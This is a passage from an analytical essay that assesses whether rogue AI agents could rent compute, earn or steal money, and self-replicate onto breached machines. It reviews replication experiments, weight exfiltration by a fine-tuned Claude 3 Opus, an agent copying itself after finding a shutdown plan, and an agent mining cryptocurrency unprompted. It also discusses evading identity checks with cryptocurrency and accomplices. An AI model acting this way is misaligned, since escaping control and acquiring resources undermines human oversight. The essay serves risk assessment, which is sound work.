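GLM-5.2 has to earn about 17 times as much as the two-byte version of Qwen3.6-27B to cover its rent, but the smaller model is worse at the work that would bring in the money. If ten GLM-5.2 agents shared the server, each would need to earn about $103 a day. That is modest pay for a human programmer, but an agent's earnings would depend on how much paid work it could find and complete.

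The $100 replacement cost is probably too low for the large server. Runpod bills by the second, but AWS charges the whole fee for reserved GPU servers at booking, according to its *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*. If a copy booked eight H200s for a week at the July rate and AWS closed the account after three days without a refund, the copy would lose $5,272 in rent alone. At a 10 per cent daily loss, replacements at that cost would add $527 a day to the income each copy needs.

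It also matters whether copies are lost gradually or all at once. Losing a tenth of the copies every day and losing all of them once every ten days have similar average rates, but the second leaves no copies to earn the money for replacements. If every copy rents from the same provider or pays from the same account, one decision can shut them all down. A population could lower this risk by spreading across providers, but it would then have to meet more providers' requirements.

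### The rental market

Providers differ in what they charge, how they take payment and how much they ask about the customer. AWS, like other large cloud providers, has identity, payment and fraud checks to protect itself and its other customers. The email and text-message checks in RepliBench's AWS task establish only that the customer controls an email address and a phone number, not who the customer is. AWS's upfront fee also checks the payment method, because the charge must go through before the server starts.

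Smaller GPU providers also offer machines that can run a small population of copies. For one part of their experiment, Air and colleagues used four machines, each with one 80 GB GPU, from HyperStack in Canada, Spheron in the United States and Finland, and JarvisLabs in India. Together, these were enough to run four copies of Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers obtained the machines themselves, so the experiment does not show that an agent could have rented them.

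Peterson explains that independent hosts on the Vast.ai marketplace list their spare machines and set their own prices. An H100 there cost about $2.40 an hour in November 2026. Some listings are cheaper because the host can interrupt the customer's work, which means a lower *c* but a higher *d* in the break-even condition. If replacing a copy costs $100, a machine that saves $12 a day is worth renting only if it raises the daily loss rate by less than 12 percentage points. An interruption doesn't necessarily destroy a copy, since its files may still be there when the machine becomes available again, but Vast.ai charges for storage in the meantime.

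Akash is a compute marketplace that runs on a blockchain, the kind of shared public ledger behind cryptocurrencies, and customers can pay from a cryptocurrency wallet. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) listed an H100 on Akash at $2.73 an hour. Most other providers charged between $2 and $7 an hour for a single H100, so a customer can pay in cryptocurrency without paying a large premium.

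The models in RepliBench failed the bank-style identity check but could already handle cryptocurrency transactions. In a market that accepts cryptocurrency, a renter doesn't need a bank account to pay the rent. The host may also have less reason to check its customers. A bank can reverse a payment made with a stolen card, which leaves the host with the loss, but a cryptocurrency payment is generally final, so the host keeps the money whoever sent it.

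But paying this way doesn't fully hide the customer. Most blockchains record every payment publicly, so investigators who identify one copy's wallet may be able to find others that it paid or that paid it. The host can still shut down the machine, and the marketplace can refuse the host or the customer. An agent paid in ordinary money would also have to convert it to cryptocurrency first, usually through an exchange that checks identity.

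Prices are much easier to compare than identity checks. Providers have good reason to keep some fraud controls secret, and a written policy doesn't show how often staff enforce it. A low price or an offer to accept cryptocurrency is also poor evidence that a provider doesn't check who its customers are. The most useful figures would be the share of false sign-ups that each kind of provider catches and how long the rest last before the provider finds them. Providers could measure both by planting test accounts. Without such figures, nobody can say with much confidence how hard renting compute would be compared with the rest of the problem.

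### Rules on identifying customers

The main American attempt to make these checks compulsory is *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in January 2024. It covers "infrastructure as a service", meaning computers that customers rent over the internet, and follows a January 2021 executive order on malicious cyber activity.

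The rule would make American providers and their foreign resellers run a written customer identification programme, which the law firm Blank Rome compares to banks' know-your-customer records. It would let the department restrict certain foreign customers' access. Providers and resellers would also have to report foreign customers they knew were training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

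AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, lists the rule as proposed but not yet enacted, in a summary based on a March 2025 copy. *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a 2026 article from the identity-checking company VOVE ID, also describes the final version as still to come. According to the article, providers would have a year after the rule's publication to comply. A rule issued after the article appeared would therefore not bind them before 2027.

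The proposal is also rather poorly suited to stopping a rogue AI. Its identity checks are for foreign customers, so providers would first have to decide which customers are foreign. The reporting duty covers training, but a rogue copy could survive on inference alone. The rule would apply to American companies and their resellers and would not cover a foreign provider that rents out its own machines. The identification programme would still give investigators a record to follow after they found a suspicious account.

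Separate American rules control exports of the chips themselves. In January 2026, the bureau published the final rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. According to VOVE ID, export licences for advanced AI chips now include KYC among their conditions. This could affect foreign data centres that need a licence to buy the chips. But the condition doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States, and it can't be used to identify who is renting chips exported earlier under other terms.

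### What identity checks would achieve

Identity checks could stop an agent from renting compute only if every provider with suitable hardware applied them well, since one careless provider might be enough for a small population. Patchy checks would still make replacements more expensive and help providers find existing copies, which would raise *S* and *d*.

Suppose that each attempt to open an account costs $20 and that one attempt in five succeeds. A new account then costs $100 on average, as in the earlier example. If stricter checks let through only one attempt in fifty, the average rises to $1,000, and a copy whose compute rents for $36 a day must earn $136 a day instead of $46. If providers also recheck existing customers and remove 30 per cent of the copies each day, it must earn $336. Because *S* and *d* multiply each other, checks at sign-up and later checks together raise the amount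 a copy must earn by more than either would alone.

These numbers are all invented, but the example shows why a barrier can work even if agents sometimes get past it. Each failed attempt costs money and may leave a record that helps the provider recognise the next one. The barrier is much weaker if one successful account can host a hundred copies, because they then share the cost of getting it. Limiting how much a new customer can rent would therefore make identity checks more effective, but it would also inconvenience honest start-ups, which often want a lot of computing power at short notice.

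Checks would probably affect small and large models differently. If a lost copy costs $1,000 to replace and 10 per cent of copies are lost each day, replacement adds an average of $100 a day per copy. That triples the daily cost of a copy that rents for $50 a day but adds only a tenth to the cost of a GLM-5.2 server. But the server costs about $30,000 a month to rent, and a provider has good reason to investigate anyone who spends that much. Fewer providers have such servers, too, so an agent turned away by several might run out of alternatives. Single GPUs are so common that a comparable effort to control them would affect students, hobbyists and small firms everywhere.

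Human accomplices could undo much of this. A person with real documents can open an account and hand over control of the machine, so the provider has a correct name on file but is wrong about who is using the server. The agent might pay for this service or, as in Ånestrand's scenario, share its income with people who launched it. If an accomplice charged $500 for an account that hosted a single copy for ten days, the fee would add $50 a day to the copy's costs. That would be too much for a copy that earned $60 a day, but manageable for a GLM-5.2 server that already covered its rent.

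Accomplices bring their own risks. They can keep the agent's money, sell its location or confess to the police, and the agent can't enforce the bargain in court. They also have names and addresses, so investigators can use them to find the accounts they opened. A population of agents that relied on knowing accomplices would not be self-sustaining in the strict sense.

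## Whether it could earn or steal enough money

Under the assumptions above, a small model on one rented A100 would need to earn about $60 a day to pay its rent and replace lost copies, and GLM-5.2 would need about $1,026. Many people earn $60 a day online, and by late 2026 the best AI agents could do some of the same work to a professional standard. But the few agents known to have tried to support themselves have earned very little, apparently because they had almost no customers.

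Nobody received the largest sums reported for AI agents. Some tests credit an agent with the price a human freelancer charged for the same job, and others pay it simulated dollars for running a simulated business. These amounts help in judging whether an agent can do valuable work, but not whether a customer would find, hire and pay it.

### Running a shop

For about a month in 2025, "Claudius", an AI shopkeeper based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the experiment, which the company carried out with Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems. Claudius lost money, and Anthropic later recalled that mischievous employees had goaded it into selling goods, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss.

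In the second phase, Anthropic switched Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It gave Claudius a web browser, customer records and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. It also made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

Anthropic appointed a second agent, "Seymour Cash", as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Seymour tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. In one message, it reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a quarterly target of $15,000 and put the remaining gap at $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. An office shop can survive an error of that size, but a rogue copy with a margin of a few dollars a day would need to track its balance accurately.

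Meeting the target would have required revenue of about $163 a day. At the 50 per cent margin that Seymour demanded, that would have left about $82 a day, enough to run a copy on an A100 but far too little to run GLM-5.2. Human labour was also free. People stocked the shelves, delivered the goods and approved every purchase. They stopped the agents from agreeing to an illegal contract for onion futures and from hiring a security guard for less than California's minimum wage.

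Andon Labs also tests agents in a simulated vending business. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent manages stock, prices, fees and supplier negotiations for a simulated year, and each model's score is the average of five runs. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in a separate contest between models with competing machines, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Even if all of this were profit, it would be only about $31 a day. That could pay to run a heavily compressed small model, but probably not anything close to Opus 5.

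### Freelance work

Freelancing suits an agent better than shopkeeping because the agent can deliver its work as a file. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 projects in fields including architecture, animation and data analysis. Human professionals had already completed the projects, most of which came from the freelance platform Upwork. Each agent received the brief and the client's files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's.

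Manus, the best agent in 2025, succeeded on six (2.5 per cent) of the 240 projects in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Professionals had charged $1,720 for those six and $143,991 for the whole set, so Manus would have earned only 1.2 per cent of the money. *RLI* gives agents a spending limit of $30 per project. Manus would have earned an average of $7.17 per attempt, so it would have lost money if it had spent even a quarter of that limit on each project.

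Agents have since become much better at this. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8 per cent of the projects in July 2026. By late October, Scale Labs listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25 per cent and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83 per cent. Part of the July improvement may have come from a better set-up, which gave each agent a computer with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent to criticise its work before submission.

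These are all closed models. If open-weight models trail them by four to eight months on this benchmark, as AISI found on others, the best open model would have scored between 4 and 16 per cent in October. At 16 per cent, a project priced at the median of $200 would bring in about $32 per attempt on average. Two attempts a day would cover the $60 that a copy on an A100 needs, though a model small enough for that machine might succeed less often. Covering the cost of a GLM-5.2 server would take about 32 attempts a day.

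Unlike a freelancer, an agent in a benchmark doesn't have to win its projects. At a success rate of 16 per cent, five clients in six would receive work they had good reason to reject. Many would refuse to pay, and their reviews would put off other clients. The index also excludes jobs that require talking to the client. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) considered its tasks too self-contained for a high score to show that AI could automate a whole profession.

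An agent could protect its reputation by delivering only its good work, but it would have to recognise which work was good. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for this purpose and calibrated it on older models. The judge accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3 per cent, so at most about a third of the projects the judge accepted would have satisfied a client. One of GPT-5.5's submissions included a malformed 3D model and an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator.

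But the Center also found that success rates were no lower on projects that took humans longer, so a rogue agent might be able to choose well-paid jobs that take a person days but that it can finish in minutes.

Software is the most promising field for such jobs. *SWE-Lancer* (2025), a benchmark by Miserendino and colleagues at OpenAI, contains more than 1,400 Upwork software tasks that had paid people $1 million in total. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would have earned about $400,000. But more than half of the $1 million was for choosing the best of several proposals that human freelancers had written, a job few clients would give to an anonymous newcomer.

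### Agents told to pay for themselves

The best-known attempt to build a self-supporting agent is Conway, a project by the engineer Sigil Wen. In February 2026, Wen claimed to have created the first AI that "earns its own existence", improves itself and replicates without a human. Each of his "automatons" has a cryptocurrency wallet, which it can use to rent servers and pay for access to a model. Banyan Hill's *The Internet Is Being Rebuilt for Machines* quotes the project's website as saying that the first automaton "is earning", but gives no amount.

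Wen's comments about costs suggest that he was paying many of the bills himself. According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview with him, he loaded server credits $1,000 at a time, watched agents use them up within minutes, and maxed out his own credit cards. He was vague about which ways of making money worked, saying that agents with a profitable strategy would not advertise it. He also wrote in the project's notes that he had bought more servers. He may have had profitable agents, but none of these accounts includes figures showing a profit.

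Conway's agents also depend on commercial models such as Claude and GPT. According to Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected that this dependence undermines the claim that the agents are "sovereign".

*Can an AI agent pay for itself*, a funding appeal by a developer in Poland, gives much clearer numbers from a smaller experiment. In August 2026, an agent started with a server, instructions to pay for itself, and 21.5 USDC, a digital currency whose units are worth a dollar each. After a month it had 22.61 USDC, a gain of $1.11. The developer estimates that the server cost about $10 a day, or $300 over the month, about 270 times what the agent earned.

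The agent's work was apparently good. It entered 50 competitions for small paid tasks, had no entries rejected and came first twice, once against 128 people. All its income came from tasks posted by humans, and it never sold anything. This is one person's account, written with the agent's help to raise $8,000, but the wallet is public, so anyone can check the balance. The developer admits a better agent might have done better.

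The developer then looked for customers on x402, a payment system that lets agents buy services from one another. Its registry had 15,155 listings, with total sales of about $32,000 in 30 days. One gift-card service accounted for 68 per cent of this, and the median listing made two cents a month. Without the gift cards, sales came to about $340 a day, which would pay for at most five copies on A100s if they captured the entire market and had no other costs. Sales across the whole registry, including gift cards, would just about pay for one GLM-5.2 server.

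Agents have received somewhat more from curious people. In September 2026, an agent called Pip, from the iLands platform described earlier, emailed the philosopher Henry Shevlin to ask for paid work. He commissioned a two-page text about its life for $50, according to SMARTmania's *AI agent chtěl začít vydělávat*. *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes a similar purchase, apparently from the same agent. Together the two payments would rent an A100 for little more than a day. Both buyers paid partly for the novelty, which will wear off as more agents send such emails.

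*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a more productive case, in which an agent reportedly published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about $29 a day before costs. That income would be enough for a compressed small model if it continued, but one good week does not show that it would.

Failures are easier to find. *The Graveyard*, a page from build or die, lists 66 agents that had stopped running on a platform where a deposit funds each one. One had just added a pop-up to collect email addresses for a newsletter. The page is poor evidence of a failure rate because users shut down some of the agents themselves and the list leaves out those still running.

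### Theft and fraud

A rogue AI that stole money wouldn't need to satisfy customers. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses for 2024 to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, according to its annual report. A thousand copies that each needed $60 a day would cost about $22 million a year, or 0.13 per cent of those losses. The 100,000 rogue instances in Ånestrand's scenario would need 13 per cent if each cost the same to run.

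The comparison makes crime look easier than it is. Criminals keep less than their victims lose, because they have to pay accomplices and cover the cost of moving the money, and banks recover some of it. Human gangs also already compete for the same victims. Still, crime clearly offers enough money to sustain a small population of rogue AIs, if they could commit the crimes successfully and keep what they took.

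RepliBench offers limited evidence on fraud. Models in its tests had some success persuading simulated people to send them money. Anthropic measured theft more directly in a December 2025 study of smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money automatically. It collected 405 contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025 and had ten AI models attack copies of them on a simulated blockchain. Together, the models succeeded on 207 contracts and took about $550 million in simulated funds.

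That total is a poor guide to what an agent could steal today. The thefts had already happened, so a model might have read about the flaw in its training data, and each contract can usually be emptied only once. The researchers therefore also looked at contracts robbed after the models' training data ended, where the simulated proceeds came to $4.6 million. These thefts were new to the models, but the test still included only contracts with a flaw worth exploiting.

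A thief would have to search for such flaws, and a further test included the cost of searching. Two models examined 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Each found two new flaws worth $3,694 in all, and for OpenAI's GPT-5 the search cost $3,476. The remaining $218 would run a copy on an A100 for less than four days. Better or cheaper models could make the search far more profitable, but the owners of the contracts can use the same models to find the flaws first.

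An agent with access to somebody else's GPUs could also use them to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations for a blockchain in return for coins. Wang and colleagues (2025), a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, reported such a case in *Let It Flow*, their paper on training an agent called ROME. Alibaba's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team compared the alerts with its training records and traced them to the agent's own actions. Among other things, the agent had diverted GPUs to mining, although none of its tasks called for this.

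The researchers regarded the mining as a side effect of reinforcement learning, training in which a model tries many actions and learns from the rewards. The paper is evidence that an agent can start using computers to make money without anyone asking it to. It does not show that ROME wanted money, planned to pay for its own survival or understood who would own the coins. It also does not report how much the agent mined or whether anyone received the coins.

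Cryptocurrency mining would be a poor way to support a population on rented machines, because GPUs generally earn much less from mining than they cost to rent. Mining is profitable when somebody else pays for the machines, but an agent that already controls somebody else's GPUs can run copies of itself on them, so it needs the money less.

### Uneven income and crowded markets

Wen expects his agents' returns to resemble those of start-ups, with most failing and a few doing very well. Average earnings can then exceed expenses even while nearly every copy is going bankrupt. Suppose 100 copies each need $60 a day, and five earn $1,500 a day while the rest earn nothing. The average is $75 a day, but 95 copies will lose their servers unless they get help.

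The copies could solve this by pooling their money. Qu and colleagues describe a design in which all copies pay into and draw from one wallet, and in the example the pool would have a surplus of $1,500 a day. The five successful copies could also make more copies of themselves and let the others disappear. However, a shared wallet gives investigators a single target, and copying the successful ones helps only if they succeeded through skill and there are more customers to find.

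Income can also be uneven over time. An agent that wins a $700 prize every ten days averages $70 a day, which is more than it needs. But if it starts with no savings and its host bills by the hour, it will lose its server long before the first prize arrives.

Copies of one model are also likely to have the same ideas about how to make money. If a line of work brings in $6,000 a day in total, it can support 100 copies that each need $60 a day, and adding another would leave them all with slightly less than they need. They might agree not to undercut each other, but Vending Times reports that in Andon Labs' simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it.

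Qu and colleagues acknowledge that profitable opportunities disappear over time. They propose an agent that monitors its profits, tries new strategies on a small scale, and abandons those that fail. In a large economy this could work for some time, since people pay for far more kinds of work than a few thousand copies could exhaust. I therefore think crowding is a better reason to expect a rogue population to stay small than to expect it to die out. A population that earned money only by selling to other agents would be an exception, because in August 2026 that market was too small to support more than a handful of copies.

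### Getting paid

An agent needs somewhere to receive money, and a bank or freelance platform can freeze its account once it suspects that no person is behind the account. Qu and colleagues call this a significant barrier to long-term operation, but they argue that a cryptocurrency wallet belongs to whoever holds its key and that nobody can disable it at the level of the blockchain itself. An agent paid in cryptocurrency could spend it directly with hosts that accept it, such as those on Akash.

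The reply is weaker for the currencies agents have used so far. The developer in Poland kept the agent's money in USDC, and Circle, which issues USDC, can block an address from moving it. An agent could hold a currency with no issuer, such as bitcoin, but its value might fall by a fifth in the week before the rent is due.

A wallet also doesn't bring in customers. Most clients paying for freelance work hire through platforms that check whom they are paying, and the markets open to an anonymous wallet have many sellers and very few buyers. An agent could get around this by using a human accomplice's account, at the cost and risk described earlier. It could also steal cryptocurrency, which would require no customers, but investigators and the victim would be watching the stolen coins on a public ledger.

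A rogue AI would also have to avoid being robbed. Qu and colleagues warn that attackers could plant instructions in the material an agent reads and trick it into sending its money away. Anthropic's employees got tungsten cubes out of Claudius by talking to it. An agent operating illegally could not ask a court or a bank to return what it lost.

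## Whether it could copy itself onto machines it breaks into

An agent that takes over other people's computers doesn't have to pay for compute, but it has to break into a machine, install a working copy of itself there, and leave that copy able to do the same. Researchers have tested this in increasingly demanding experiments since 2025. By mid-2026, open-weight models had completed the whole cycle on vulnerable machines set up for the tests. The experiments are much weaker evidence about whether an agent could find enough suitable machines on the real internet, or how soon their owners would notice.

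### Copying with access already given

The simplest experiments test whether an agent can copy itself onto a device it already has access to, without having to break in. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes such tests at Fudan University in Shanghai on 32 AI systems, each combining a different model with the same scaffold. The researchers asked each system to replicate itself, without telling it how. The device had only basic software, so the agent had to install whatever was missing, copy its weights and scaffold across, and start both. For safety, the researchers ran the tests in containers (closed-off software environments) on their own server. A trial succeeded if the new model and scaffold were both running and answering requests.

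Of the 32 systems, 11 replicated in at least one of their ten trials. The success rate rose with size, from 10 per cent for a model with 14 billion weights to 70 per cent for one with 123 billion. The figure of 11 is probably an undercount, because a system with a 10 per cent chance of success in each trial would fail all ten about 35 per cent of the time.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested more capable models than these on separate parts of replication and judged the risk to be minimal. Pan and colleagues objected that the companies had not published enough about their scaffolds for others to repeat the tests. The scaffold Pan and colleagues used made the model review what it had learned and plan three steps ahead before each action, which may explain part of the difference in results.

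The Fudan team also ran harder tests, in which the target lacked software or disk space, or the agent had to avoid being shut down. Agents sometimes succeeded at these too. In another test, an agent working on an unrelated task came across a plan to shut it down, and in some runs it copied itself without being told to.

Critics thought the team had exaggerated the significance of a simple task. The agent already had access to the other machine, and the programs that start the model and the scaffold already existed, so it only had to copy files, install software and run commands in the right order. Computer viruses have long copied themselves without AI.

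The criticism is fair as a reply to claims that these systems had become dangerous, since they did not have to earn money or defeat any real security, and nobody was trying to remove the copies. But the agents did more than a virus, which copies a small, finished program. They installed a working language model with all the software it depends on and dealt with errors along the way, so for some freely available models, installing a copy was no longer a serious obstacle.

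*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would copy themselves without a direct request. According to Air and colleagues, over half of the models tried to do so under operational pressure. The models had access to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines with software that starts and stops programs on request. Starting more copies of a program is a routine way to handle a heavy workload on such a cluster, so an attempt to replicate does not imply a wish to survive.

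A model's inclination to copy itself also depends heavily on circumstances. Air and colleagues cite tests in which Claude 3 Opus was fine-tuned on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then exfiltrated its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in the control condition.

### Breaking in first

In May 2026, Palisade Research tested the break-in and the copying together. Air and colleagues built four web applications, each with one deliberate and fairly easy flaw, and left out the security software that would normally detect or block an attack. In most runs, the agent started on one simulated machine and had to take over another running one of these applications. The researchers gave the agent the target and told it to break in and install a working copy of a model and scaffold, but it had to find the flaw itself.

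The researchers tracked eight milestones. Four covered the break-in: finding the web application, obtaining login details, logging in, and gaining full control of the machine. The other four covered the copying: finding the model's files, transferring the weights, starting the model on the new machine, and getting an answer from it. A run counted as a success only if it reached the eighth milestone. Results against the first of the four applications included these:

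| Model | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 of 124 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 of 59 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 of 36 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 of 40 | 29 | 81% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5 | 47 of 50 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 of 82 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

Air and colleagues emphasise success rates that exclude runs in which the model refused the task. This makes sense for measuring ability, but it greatly raises the rate for GPT-5.4, which refused more than half the time. With refusals included, a person using GPT-5.4 through OpenAI's service would have got a working copy from about one run in seven.

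The closed models, Claude and GPT, installed the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B rather than their own, which stayed on Anthropic's and OpenAI's servers. The 81 per cent for Opus 4.6 is therefore its success rate at breaking into a vulnerable machine and installing Qwen there. Air and colleagues included the closed models to estimate what open-weight models might do once they caught up.

Qwen3.6-27B, which is small enough to run on a single 80 GB GPU, had the same success rate as GPT-5.4. The exact match is partly luck, because with so few runs either model's true rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 50 per cent. Still, the result shows that an agent doesn't need one of the largest models to complete the sequence.

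Opus 4.6 improved on Opus 4 only in installing and running the copied model after the break-in, which is ordinary system administration. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it transferred the weights in only eight and got a working copy in two. Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 of 36 and got a working copy in 29. Palisade linked the rise from 6 to 81 per cent to better autonomous hacking and coding, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, but Opus 4 already broke into this target every time, so its hacking score could not have risen. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much better Opus 4.6 would be at breaking into a well-defended machine.

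Qwen3.6-27B obtained login details in 28 of 48 runs, gained full control of the machine in all 28, and produced a working copy of itself in 16. It failed more often at the break-in (20 runs) than at the copying (12 runs). Harder targets would probably reduce its success rate substantially.

### From one copy to a chain

To start a population, a copy must be able to make further copies. Air and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. After a successful run, they saved the state of the newly occupied machine and used it as the starting point for an attack on another application. The success rate was 19 per cent for the first hop, 9 per cent for the second and 6 per cent for the third. Again, the model never refused.

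The decline may not mean that the copies got worse, since they had the same weights as the original and the targets differed from hop to hop. At the third hop, the agents gained full control in 90 of 94 runs. The open-weight models then had to launch a second agent to do the copying, so that neither agent would fill its context window. They launched it in only 29 runs, and only six of these ended with a working copy. A better scaffold might prevent many of these failures.

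Refusals would matter more in a real chain of copies than in a single test, because a copy that refuses the instructions passed to it doesn't replicate further. At the third hop, the model refused in 327 of 421 runs. Palisade could discard those runs and start again, which a population of rogue AIs couldn't do without human help.

In a more realistic test, Air and colleagues used the four rented machines described earlier. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first machine and did not intervene after that. The model broke into the second machine and installed a copy of itself, which did the same to the third, and the copy there reached the fourth. The three hops took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, and the final copy was working when the researchers stopped the experiment.

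This is good evidence that such a chain can work, but one chain is too few to estimate how often it would. If each hop succeeded a third of the time, only one attempt in 27 would complete all three. People had also done the searching in advance by choosing machines with suitable GPUs, putting a flaw on each target, and arranging for every copy to find the next target under the same name.

Pan has also extended the Fudan work to remote computers. In his more recent experiments, models given a little prompting broke into other systems and chose to copy themselves there to get more resources, without further human help.

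### A worm on a simulated company network

The worm that Guan and colleagues built in Toronto faced a more varied network than Palisade's agents did. The network's 33 virtual machines included servers, workstations and small connected devices, and the worm was not told which flaw each machine had. On average, it correctly identified 31.3 flaws, gained full control of 23.1 machines and spread to 20.4 machines in a week. The most successful runs produced seven generations of copies.

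Only 44 per cent of attempts to take over a machine worked, but the worm reached most of the network because its copies kept retrying machines that had resisted earlier attempts. Once it controlled a machine, it installed a copy 88 per cent of the time. Guan and colleagues had given it special tools for the installation after finding that the agent made persistent errors without them. The 88 per cent is therefore not comparable with Palisade's figures, because Palisade's agents installed their copies with general-purpose tools.

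Most of the copies were also incomplete, because only five of the 33 machines represented computers with GPUs. Even on those five, the main experiments did not test whether the worm could install its model, because the researchers ran the model for every copy on a shared pool of GPUs. They acknowledge that this may have made the worm spread faster than it would have from a single machine. In separate tests, the full installation worked in 22 of 32 attempts.

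The worm could also use flaws that became public after its model's training ended. It took over machines with such flaws in 41 of 67 attempts, using published information about them. Fixing one set of flaws would stop an ordinary worm but might therefore only slow this one, although each fix would still protect the machine that received it.

Guan and colleagues made the network easier to attack than a real one. Every machine could connect to every other and had at least one flaw that the worm could exploit. None had antivirus software, an active firewall or a system for detecting intruders. The experiment therefore did not test how well an agent could find suitable targets where they are rare.

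### The arithmetic of spread

Palisade's hop rates look discouraging for a rogue AI at first. With one try at each hop, the chance that Qwen3.5-122B-A10B would complete a chain of three is:

0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001

That is about one in a thousand. Counting refusals as failures makes it about one in 11,000. But a copy that fails once can try again, on the same machine or another. Whether a population grows depends on how many new copies each one makes before somebody removes it. If a copy has time for *n* tries and each succeeds with probability *p*, the average number is:

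R = n × p

The population tends to grow when *R*, the average number of new copies each copy makes, is above 1, and dies out when it is below 1. To bring *R* above 1, a copy needs 17 tries at a 6 per cent success rate, or two at 81 per cent.

Growth on average does not guarantee that a particular copy will start a lasting population. Suppose that every copy gets the same number of tries, that each try succeeds or fails independently, and that there are always more machines to attack. The chance that all the descendants of a single copy will eventually disappear can then be calculated:

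| Success rate per try | Tries needed for growth | Average new copies | Chance that the line dies out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 17 | 1.02 | 96% |
| 19% | 6 | 1.14 | 72% |
| 33% | 4 | 1.32 | 45% |
| 81% | 2 | 1.62 | 6% |

If each try has a 6 per cent chance of success, a single copy that gets 17 tries would almost certainly leave no lasting population, even though *R* is just above 1. With 25 such copies starting separately, there would be about a 65 per cent chance that at least one would leave a lasting population. Launching an agent many times would therefore be much more likely to establish a lasting population than a single escape.

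A copy would have time to make this many tries. Air and colleagues found that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so 17 tries would take at most 17 hours. They cite a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant that puts the median time for a company to detect an intruder at ten days. If a copy lasted that long and made one try an hour, it would make 240 tries and, at a 6 per cent success rate, produce about 14 new copies. But it would have to find a machine worth attacking for each try, and a machine that has resisted one attempt may well resist the next.

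The Toronto results allow a similar estimate. The worm had a 44 per cent chance of taking over a machine and an 88 per cent chance of then installing a copy, so each attempt had about a 39 per cent chance of success. At that rate, the number of copies grows if each copy makes three attempts. If the worm also has to install its model, the chance falls to about 30 per cent and each copy needs four attempts.

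### Palisade's simulator

Palisade also built a public simulator in which each copy goes on to make more copies, using the success rates and replication times from its tests. The Decoder reports that in one scenario Opus produced 13,000 copies within 12 hours. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets, and Palisade's researchers describe the result as an upper limit.

The number is easy to reproduce approximately. If every copy makes one try every 45 minutes and succeeds 81 per cent of the time, the population grows by 81 per cent in each round. Twelve hours contain 16 rounds:

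1.81^16 ≈ 13,000

The result depends heavily on the success rate. At 33 per cent, one copy would become about 100 in the same time, and at 6 per cent it would become two or three.

Reaching 13,000 copies also requires every new copy to be as capable as Opus. In the experiment, Opus installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which succeeded at most 19 per cent of the time. If the original Opus agent kept installing Qwen copies and each of them succeeded at that rate, there would be about 65 copies after 12 hours. Reaching 13,000 would take an open-weight model as good as Opus 4.6, or stolen Opus weights, and many target machines large enough to run the model.

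The assumption of unlimited targets matters even more. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that have suitable GPUs, are reachable over the internet, and have flaws that current open-weight models can exploit. They did not test this search. If only one machine in a thousand were suitable and every attempt still took 45 minutes, the success rate for Opus would fall from 81 per cent to 0.081 per cent, and the population would take nearly four weeks to double instead of less than an hour. An agent could probably rule out most unsuitable machines much faster than that, but the example shows that the simulator's output is a poor guide to speed on the real internet.

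Growth in the Toronto experiment was much slower than exponential. The number of copies rose roughly in a straight line at first, then more slowly as only the difficult machines remained. The worm took about five days to reach half the network. Under the simulator's assumptions, a model that succeeds on a third of its tries would have taken about seven hours. Guan and colleagues attribute the slow pace to the hundreds of model calls the agent makes for each target. Better hardware and more efficient models would shorten this delay, but they would not increase the number of vulnerable machines.

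### Soft targets and conspicuous transfers

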